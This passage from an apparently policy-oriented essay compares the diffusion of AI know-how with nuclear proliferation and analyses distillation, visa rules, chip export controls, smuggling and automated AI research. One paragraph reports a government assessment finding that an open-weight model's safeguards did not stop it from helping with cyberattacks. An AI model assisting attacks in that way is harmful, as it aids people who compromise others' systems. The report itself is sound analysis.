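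Dennis concludes that even good scientists with all the paperwork struggle to build a weapon they have never built before. But Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and both of the bombs that failed had a new kind of core made of uranium hydride. The novel design may therefore explain the failures as much as inexperience does. MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that the first tests in other countries all seem to have worked, which counts against their own argument.

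The Soviet Union tried to copy the first American plutonium bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it, but Soviet scientists still took four years to build one, slightly longer than the original Manhattan Project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many. He ended up needing many times more, because his team had to repeat the American calculations and experiments. But the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, so nobody can say how much of the four years was due to missing know-how.

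Britain provides a rough test of how much tacit knowledge matters. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so when the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, Britain still had people with direct experience of the bomb, while the Soviet Union had only documents. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, Britain should have been quicker than the Soviet Union, but it took five years from the start of its programme in 1947. Experience may still have mattered, since Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, but the comparison suggests that money and political will can make up for much of its absence.

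Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, which seems about right. Dennis also points out that know-how can stop being tacit. When biologists first used PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now a laboratory buys a machine with the know-how built in, so new users get it without any of the original experts moving.

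### Why centrifuges spread

The main challenge to this view comes from the history of the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas very fast to separate out the isotope needed for a bomb. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any country can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled equipment. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), one of the main findings was that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

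Kemp's explanation is that the basic centrifuge has hardly changed since the 1960s, while ordinary engineering has improved everywhere. Machining that was state of the art in 1955 is now routine. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme is still hard, and Kemp thinks this difficulty stopped Libya and possibly Iraq. Most of the countries that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp therefore wants governments to worry less about equipment and more about why states want weapons.

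American officials had anticipated the problem. Around 1960 they paid the company Union Carbide to build centrifuges, partly to find out how easily other countries could do the same. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, cites Kemp's account that a team of no more than 15 people mastered the machine within 15 months. The team started, however, from a design that the engineer Gernot Zippe had worked on in the Soviet Union and then reproduced in a laboratory in Virginia. According to the archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, Union Carbide concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could build a small secret plant, but would need foreign help to do it quickly.

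Montgomery replies in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that foreign assistance can slow a country down. The main example is Abdul Qadeer Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco, used them in Pakistan and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan gave up a simpler centrifuge of its own to pursue the stolen one, which took six years to finish, compared with an average of two years for simple home-grown designs.

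Khan's customers did no better, except for North Korea. Because they all used the same parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for, and in 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying components to Libya. Knowledge of the design also helped the people who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges. North Korea succeeded by choosing a better model and quickly learning to make the parts itself, but its first nuclear test used plutonium and did not depend on Khan's centrifuges.

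Montgomery and Kemp disagree less than they seem to. Kemp's own estimates of six years and two years fit both arguments. A simple technology that doesn't change gets easier to build every decade, while a complicated one is hard to copy without the people who designed it. Khan's customers are also a poor sample, since countries that bought their programmes from a smuggler probably couldn't have built them alone.

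How easily rivals can catch up in AI therefore depends on whether they want to copy a fixed level of capability or keep up with the frontier. Once a developer has reached a given level, it gets cheaper every year. But the frontier keeps moving, and the people who advance it keep acquiring know-how that others lack. Concentrated expertise could therefore keep a country permanently in the lead without keeping any given capability from its rivals for long.

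### Scientists for hire

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists suddenly had little money and the freedom to leave. Western governments feared that poorer states would hire them. In 1992 the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, as NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* describes. The scientists proposed projects, and the centre found governments to pay for them. A sister centre in Kyiv did similar work.

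By December 2017 the Moscow centre had paid $569.4 million in research grants to more than 76,000 scientists, according to its own fact sheet (ISTC). That is about $7,500 per person over more than two decades, which is cheap for a security programme. But most recipients stayed at institutes that also did weapons work, so the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned that these scientists might still be spending part of their time on weapons.

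In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) tested whether such grants worked by surveying 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The figure was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among the rest, according to a summary of Ball's lecture on the survey (*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*).

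Russian grants did not have a similar effect, according to the survey's published abstract, which is evidence against the explanation that grant winners were better scientists with better prospects at home. A bigger weakness is that the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons, because Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes. Also, many scientists who tell an interviewer that they would consider a job in North Korea might never take one.

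In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) found that the feared exodus of former Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states never happened, although many scientists moved to the West. Very few seem to have gone to hostile states, but Iran, for instance, appears to have hired Vyacheslav Danilenko to teach its engineers about detonators. Countries that built a bomb almost never gave foreigners an important role. Instead, they sent their own students to foreign laboratories and brought them home. South Africa sent people to Germany and the United States in the 1960s, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. Carrigan criticizes governments for ignoring incoming students while they watched for departing experts.

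Carrigan also gives an example of how foreign training can prevent mistakes. Iran's centrifuges kept breaking apart because technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor turning more than 60,000 times a minute. Iran's engineers eventually discovered the cause, but someone who had worked in a centrifuge plant could have told them to wear gloves. Iran lost some machines and probably a few weeks.

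### How AI know-how travels

AI developers can usually find such mistakes faster, because they can run thousands of small training experiments in a month and quickly see which failed, while a country can test only a few bombs. Mistakes in the largest training runs are much more expensive, so experience matters most there. AI know-how can also spread in several ways without the experts moving.

AI researchers still publish a great deal. A single conference now accepts thousands of papers a year, whereas American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940. The leading American developers now keep their best methods to themselves, but others can learn a lot from a product even if its maker explains nothing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems step by step, but did not publish its training method. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek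 released R1, which did much the same thing, along with a paper describing how it was trained. R1 briefly matched the best American system, according to Stanford University's AI Index (cited in Business Today, 2026).

DeepSeek's engineers had a great advantage over whoever came up with the idea because they had seen it work. Dennis makes the same point about the plutonium bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists weren't sure it would explode, but everyone since has known that it can.

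Releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spreads a capability far more completely than publishing a paper does. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text on a popular site where people vote between anonymous answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Someone who downloads K3 can use and adapt it without knowing how Moonshot trained it, but still couldn't build the next Kimi.

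An attacker may need only a downloadable copy of a model to misuse it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testing institutes, found K3 well below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. But K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 within hours, but no government can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

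Distillation, or training on a rival's answers, lets a developer copy what another company's experts achieved without learning how they achieved it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's K3 is so much better at ordinary text than at hacking. This is plausible because American models often refuse to write attacks, so their answers contain few good exploits to copy. If so, a developer's safeguards also make some of its experts' work harder to copy. But K3's uneven abilities could have other causes, such as what Moonshot chose to work on, so they are only weak evidence that Moonshot distilled American models.

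A developer that depends on distillation can't get far ahead of the rival whose answers it copies. Khan's customers had a similar problem with a design they didn't understand. Moonshot, however, clearly has engineers who can train a large model themselves, so copied answers would supplement their own work.

People also carry know-how home, and here AI fits Carrigan's pattern well. Before founding Moonshot, Yang Zhilin wrote widely cited papers in the United States with some of the field's best-known researchers. Of the ten researchers Sheehan and Zhuang traced from American to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. The professors may matter most in the long run, because each can train dozens of students who never need to go abroad.

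Know-how now also flows from China to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups build their products on Kimi and on Alibaba's Qwen models. An American engineer who wants to know how to train a strong model cheaply can learn a lot from Chinese papers.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put Chinese developers months behind the frontier. They would be years behind if tacit knowledge slowed the spread of AI as it may have slowed the spread of the bomb. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of capability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the American testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI (2026)).

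Other estimates of the gap are smaller. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Stanford's AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. It also says the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas on Epoch AI's index every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

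Much of the disagreement comes from what each source measures. A small difference in score can represent many months of work, particularly on a test that the best models have nearly mastered. Rankings based on people's votes reward pleasant, clear answers, and a model can excel at those while trailing on long research tasks. The institutions may also have leanings, since CAISI belongs to a government competing with China and Mozilla has long advocated open software. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months, close to CAISI's eight, is probably the best single figure for the whole period.

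The lag may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that it could reach nine months because of American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Neither has much to do with where experts live. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and a developer with far fewer chips would fall behind even if its engineers knew everything OpenAI's do. Seven months is therefore the most that missing know-how alone could have held China back, unless Chinese developers have some other large advantage that hides the effect.

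Open-weight models give a more direct measure of how long a capability stays with the company that first developed it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to another Epoch AI estimate. If an American developer finds that its new model can do something dangerous, regulators can expect to have only about four months before anyone can download a model with similar overall ability. The lag may be longer for a particular skill, as K3's weakness at cyberattacks shows.

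A host government considering slowing its developers down needs to know more than how far behind their competitors are now. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how the gap would change during a slowdown. They separate the progress China makes with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning staff.

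A simple model shows why the division matters. Measure capability in years of American progress at today's pace. Suppose that American developers advance by *g* a year, so *g* is 1 now, and that Chinese developers would advance by *h* a year on their own. They also learn from the leader, and the further behind they are, the more there is to learn. If *L* is the lag, let this add *λL* a year. The lag stops changing when the two countries advance at the same speed:

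$$g = h + \lambda L, \quad\text{so}\quad L = \frac{g-h}{\lambda}$$

A seven-month lag is consistent with very different values of *h*. China might progress at 30% of the American pace on its own and learn a lot from the United States (*λ* = 1.2), or progress at 60% of that pace and learn less (*λ* = 0.69).

| Chinese progress without American sources | Lag now | Lag if China learns half as easily from the leader | Lag if American developers halve their pace |
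|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of today's American pace | 7 months | 14 months | 2 months |
| 60% of today's American pace | 7 months | 14 months | None: China overtakes |

All the lags are in months of progress at today's American pace, and the 30% and 60% are invented for illustration. In both rows, making American know-how harder to copy doubles the lag. But if the United States slows down, it stays ahead in the upper row and loses its lead in the lower one. We can't tell from today's lag which row is closer to the truth. The growing number of strong researchers who train and work in China suggests the lower one, although the country's shortage of chips is evidence for the upper.

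The model treats *h* as fixed, although Chinese developers might speed up if they saw a chance to lead, or slow down if they had fewer American ideas to build on. It also leaves out the possibility that AI agents will do much of the research themselves, in which case anyone who stole a model could gain some of its makers' expertise.

### Rules on people

Governments have tried to keep know-how at home by controlling where experts go and what foreigners can learn. The American rule on deemed exports, which caused Anthropic a lot of trouble in June, applies to conversations as well as files. A company in California needs a licence to show controlled technical data to a Chinese engineer if it would need one to send the same data to China.

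Besides permanent residents, the rule exempts published information and most research that universities intend to publish. It also covers only technology on the government's control lists, which include a lot about designing and making advanced chips but much less about training models. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule added the weights of the most powerful closed models, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would scrap that rule. Most of what an engineer learns about running a large training job has therefore remained outside these controls.

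Extending the rule to training methods would be difficult. A company can restrict a file to some of its staff, but much of the valuable know-how is in conversations about why an experiment failed. Foreign engineers kept out of those conversations would be far less useful to the company. After they left the company, the rule would be as hard to enforce as trade secret law.

Visa rules work earlier, by deciding who can come to learn. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that it says support China's military. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee applied to every nationality, so it was not much of a security measure. It was also a bigger burden on a start-up or a university than on Google.

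Chinese researchers had other reasons to feel unwelcome. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays from 2018, border officials who searched researchers' phones and computers, and a series of espionage-related prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Nearly nine in ten of the established researchers Sheehan and Zhuang traced stayed anyway, but newer researchers seem less likely to come to the United States.

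A visa ban meant to slow China down would also keep researchers in China who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Suppose that 100 talented Chinese students want to study in the United States. If they get visas, ten eventually take their training back to China and the rest work elsewhere. If they don't, all 100 work in China with less training. In this rough example, the ban reduces China's expertise only if each returning researcher would contribute more than ten who never left.

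Most probably aren't, though a few might be. Yang Zhilin is a plausible example, but a visa officer can't tell which 23-year-old will found the next Moonshot. The sum is also too favourable to the ban because it leaves out what the United States loses when the other 90 never arrive. But it is too harsh on the ban in assuming that every student without a visa would work on AI in China, since some would go to Britain or Canada, or leave AI altogether.

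The United States has made this kind of mistake before. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected he was a communist. The government kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then sent him to China, where he led the development of the country's first ballistic missiles. Some of his knowledge was probably out of date after five years away from secret work, but he still knew how to organise a research programme, which Kemp considers the hardest part.

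Limiting access to secrets by job would do less harm than a visa rule. Most staff at a frontier developer, whatever their nationality, don't need copies of the model's weights or the full details of its training methods. Restricting these to the staff who need them would protect the secrets that are easiest to carry away, and the company could still hire foreign recruits. It wouldn't stop experienced people from taking their judgement to a rival, but neither does a visa rule once those people are in the country.

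China has its own limits, though they are mostly informal and the evidence comes from press reports. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities were apparently worried that travellers might reveal secrets or that American officials might detain them. A few weeks later, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

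Such limits would help China keep the experts it already has, since an engineer without a passport can't take a job at OpenAI. They would also cut those engineers off from conferences and informal conversations abroad, where they might learn things that no American developer publishes. Losing that contact was a serious disadvantage when nearly all the best research was American. The disadvantage shrinks as more people who can teach each other gather in Beijing and Hangzhou, partly because of American visa rules.

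## Controlling chips instead of people

Rules on people work poorly because engineers take their knowledge with them when they move. But training a frontier model also takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a government can count, stop at a port or forbid companies to sell.

### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. One is that compute is detectable, because a large training run needs a building that is hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the most powerful known AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 homes use.

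Compute is also excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published method for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. There is no equivalent measure for researchers, and citation counts, a common substitute, favour older people and popular fields. Finally, only a few companies can make advanced chips, so a government that wants to control the chips has few places to watch.

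Sastry and colleagues rate several parts of AI development on each property:

| | Compute | Researchers | Algorithms | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but their order seems right. There is also a moral reason to prefer controls on chips. Researchers have rights to privacy and free association, which limit what a decent government can do to track them or stop them working together.

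Tracking chips can show how much computing someone does but not what it is for. Someone who already has a trained model can run a copy on relatively few chips, so chip controls are much better at limiting who can train a frontier model than who can use one. They also do little to restrict small specialised models, some of which could be dangerous.

### Who controls each step

The machines, factories and data centres behind a frontier model are in several countries. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design the chips in the United States. Factories print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Developing these machines took decades and billions of dollars, so a competitor is unlikely to appear soon.

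TSMC, in Taiwan, has almost 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The chips also need very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the parts into a finished chip.

| Step | Main companies | Government with direct authority |
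|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, many smaller firms | The country where the building is |
| Training the model | Frontier developers | The developer's host government |

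The United States has more power over this chain than the table suggests. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers some goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC's factories depend on American machines and software, so TSMC needs US permission to make certain chips for Chinese customers, even though neither the factory nor the customer is in the United States. Since January 2025, chip factories have also had to treat an advanced chip as restricted unless an approved company designed it or the factory can show that it isn't restricted.

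Washington still depends on its allies for some steps. After American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, but it could reverse that decision. In November 2026 the Senate was considering a bill to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

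China can apply pressure too. In 2025 it cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Lutnick said that letting Nvidia sell chips to China again was necessary to restart those supplies. A concentrated supply chain gives power to whoever controls a step in it, and China controls some of the steps before chip manufacturing.

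The American government can also choose not to use its power. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule from the Commerce Department's export bureau, ended the bureau's presumption against licensing sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which was one generation behind the best. The rule caps these sales at half the volume sold in the United States. IFP estimates that the cap could allow sales of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026.

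### Engineers in one country, chips in another

Engineers use chips over a network, so they can work thousands of kilometres from them. Much of Anthropic's compute is in Indiana, for example. When the engineers and the chips are both in the United States, the federal government has authority over both. When they are in different countries, either government can stop the work without the other's help, but each sees only part of it, which a developer can exploit.

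The *New York Times* reported that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for China's Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia (cited in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Either China or Malaysia could shut down a project like this, but China wants its developers to succeed and Malaysia wants the investment.

The United States had the strongest reason to object, but its law controlled where the chips went and who owned them, not who used them. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. But a Singaporean company could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer, because the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting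 out computing power isn't an export.

The department narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or resells the chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule covers a customer if it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in one of these countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12,000,000.

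A chip's total processing performance is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022, does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The threshold in H100s is therefore

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}980 \times 8} \approx 760$$

A Chinese developer can't train a frontier model on 760 H100s. Colossus, by comparison, had 200,000 chips in 2025. The developer also can't easily get round the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of many places, because the rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one. To use 100,000 H100s without a licence, it would need more than 130 data centres with no such links. Because the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, the rule restricts training more effectively than other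 uses, such as answering customers' questions, which a developer could do from many separate sites.

Washington has no authority to switch off servers in Johor, so it enforces its rule through future chip exports. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that ignores the rule could keep its present chips but might never get Nvidia's next ones. The threat is serious because data-centre equipment goes out of date in a few years, but it would weaken if China could supply good replacements.

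The rule also puts pressure on the countries where the chips are. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company, in which case they must file monthly reports. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Malaysia could therefore lose data-centre business, and the jobs and taxes that come with it, because of a dispute between two other governments.

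Private companies have to do much of the checking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres and exporters must find out whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. That may be hard when a customer is a new company in Singapore with several layers of shareholders. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products and videos on shopping and social media sites. The chips that run these systems can usually train a language model too, and only someone who can see what the chips are running can tell which use they are being put to.

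Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. With yearly releases, its newest model would be six months old on average, compared with three months now. Moonshot would therefore fall about three months further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

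This forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule may not achieve. Moonshot's rival Z.ai is already late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One source partly blamed the delay on American developers' better defences against distillation. The rule had only just taken effect, so it can't have caused the delay, but the source said it could now push the release into 2027. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three times the size. If so, developers can make up for some of the missing chips with better engineering.

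### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Export controls work only if restricted chips stay out of the countries they're barred from, and many haven't. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, counting each chip by its top speed relative to an H100's. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

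The lower figure is the most solid, because indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Epoch AI says this is about a quarter of the compute China got legally or made itself, which implies that those sources supplied around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. On the median estimate, China had about 1.9 million in total, roughly a third of them smuggled. The smuggled share would be about 19% at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end.

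Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how customs offices record goods could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. An earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

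These ranges count against the claim that compute is easy to detect and measure. It holds for a 300-megawatt data centre, but a crate of AI servers looks much like a crate of ordinary ones. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register of AI chips, which would help inspectors notice missing ones.

Enforcement can also be slow for political reasons. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and in November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. A single government can act faster than a group, but it may also want other things from the country it is restricting.

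Even so, smuggling hasn't come close to offsetting the controls. China's 1.9 million H100-equivalents compare with about 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. OpenAI alone was using nearly as much compute as all of China had, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chinese companies clearly wanted more. By January 2026 they had reportedly ordered over two million H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, so the orders would have doubled the country's stock.

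Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which is now four years old. As a result, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

Fast memory is Huawei's biggest problem. If it has to rely on Chinese memory, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, because Nvidia's output is growing so quickly. The three main memory companies are in South Korea and the United States, so those countries have a good deal of influence over how many chips Huawei can make.

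### Do controls create a rival industry?

Critics argue that export controls speed up the Chinese chip industry. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which uses the money to make better chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned that Huawei "has got China covered" if the controls stay in place, according to ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia’s AI Empire?*. Huang had an obvious interest in selling to China, but the argument could still be right.

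Huawei expected to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese developers have adapted to the chip shortage, for instance by serving more users at once on each chip. Skills like these would remain useful if China later had as many chips as it wanted.

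But more customers don't help Huawei much while it lacks the memory and machinery to make more chips. Its revenue was due to rise by 60%, while the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Revenue understates growth in computing power, because each dollar buys more of it over time, but Huawei's share of the total is probably still shrinking. Its chips have also been hard to use. SemiAnalysis reports that they delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware.

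Lifting the controls also probably wouldn't make China give up on its own chips. China was spending heavily on chipmaking years before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. After Washington agreed to allow H200 sales, Nvidia made about 250,000 of the chips, then halted production in March 2026 while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. Chinese developers wanted the chips, but their government was less eager. Huawei would probably have had state support even without the controls, so the controls can explain only part of its growth.

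Selling chips to China also leaves less computing power for American customers. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s uses memory that could have gone into about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Because a B200 is much faster, American customers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This tradeoff exists only while memory is scarce, but manufacturers had already sold all the memory they could make in 2026.

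The controls have probably helped Huawei's sales while leaving China with far fewer chips overall. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long the controls need to work. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, and that lead lasts long enough if the most dangerous developments come before then. If they come in the late 2030s, China may by then have its own complete supply chain. Washington could then no longer withhold chips, and customs records would no longer show how many China had.

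### When AI does the research

People have so far supplied the expertise for AI development, but AI agents now do some of the research. Because these agents run on chips, a government that controls chips can also limit how much research a developer gets done.

A simple formula shows what automation could do to the value of human experts. Suppose that agents can do a share *p* of the work in each research project and that people do the rest. If the agents' share takes up no human time, each researcher can finish more projects by a factor of

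$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

If agents do half the work (*p* = 50%), each researcher gets twice as much done. At 90% it is ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times. Real gains would be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work. As long as some tasks still need a person, automation makes the few people who can do them more valuable, and where they live matters more. Once agents can do everything, where researchers live hardly matters. Frazier and Chandar's figure for OpenAI, 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human labour, would put *p* at about 76% if all of that work were useful research. People would still do about a quarter of the work, so good researchers are probably worth more there now.

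Agents need chips, however. If two developers have equally good researchers and models but one has a tenth of the compute, that one can run only about a tenth as many agents. A shortage of chips then becomes a shortage of researchers too, so export controls would hold China back more than they do today, and visa rules would matter less. But agents may find ways to train models with less compute. If Ball is right that any given capability costs about a tenth as much a year later, a developer with a tenth of the chips can reach today's frontier in about a year, and faster research would shorten that delay.

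Automation also changes which governments have power over developers. A company can't easily move its engineers out of San Francisco, but it can copy a model to a data centre in another country within hours. The agglomeration rent that keeps developers in the Bay Area would shrink, so a threat to leave California would be more credible. Data centres are much harder to move. The chips and other hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion, and few places have enough spare electricity for a site that large. Power would shift from California, which has the engineers, to the federal government and to states such as Tennessee and Indiana, which have the chips.

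The November rule fits automated research less well than it fits training. Many agents can work separately, so a developer could spread them over small, unconnected data centres, each below the threshold of 760 H100s. The agents would still need a large site for their biggest experiments. Although the rule tightened control of the machines on which an automated researcher runs, it also formally repealed the Biden administration's licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful models, the files that would contain such a researcher.

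An inspector who counts chips also can't tell whether a developer is using them to answer customers' questions or to design its next model, because both use the same hardware. To find out, a government needs the developer's records and staff who will explain them, which it can most easily demand from a company inside its borders.

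## Whether fewer governments make agreement easier

If only the United States or only China limits AI development, developers in the other country can carry on, so a lasting limit needs an agreement between governments. An agreement between these two would cover about 82% of the world's AI compute and almost all frontier models, whereas a climate treaty has to bind dozens of large emitters. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether having so few parties makes agreement easier.

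### The case for small numbers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better at providing things that benefit every member, because each member gets a large share of the benefit. Suppose a safety limit would prevent $100 billion a year in expected damage worldwide and cost $20 billion a year to enforce. A country that gets a quarter of the benefit gains $25 billion, so it would pay for the limit even if no other country contributed. If 40 countries share the benefit equally, each gets $2.5 billion and would rather wait for someone else to pay.

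This argument applies only partly to AI. Two governments host most of the developers, so they would bear most of the burden of a limit on AI development, but they would get only some of the benefit, because avoiding a disaster would help people everywhere. Neither government could enforce the limit alone, since it can't stop the other's developers.

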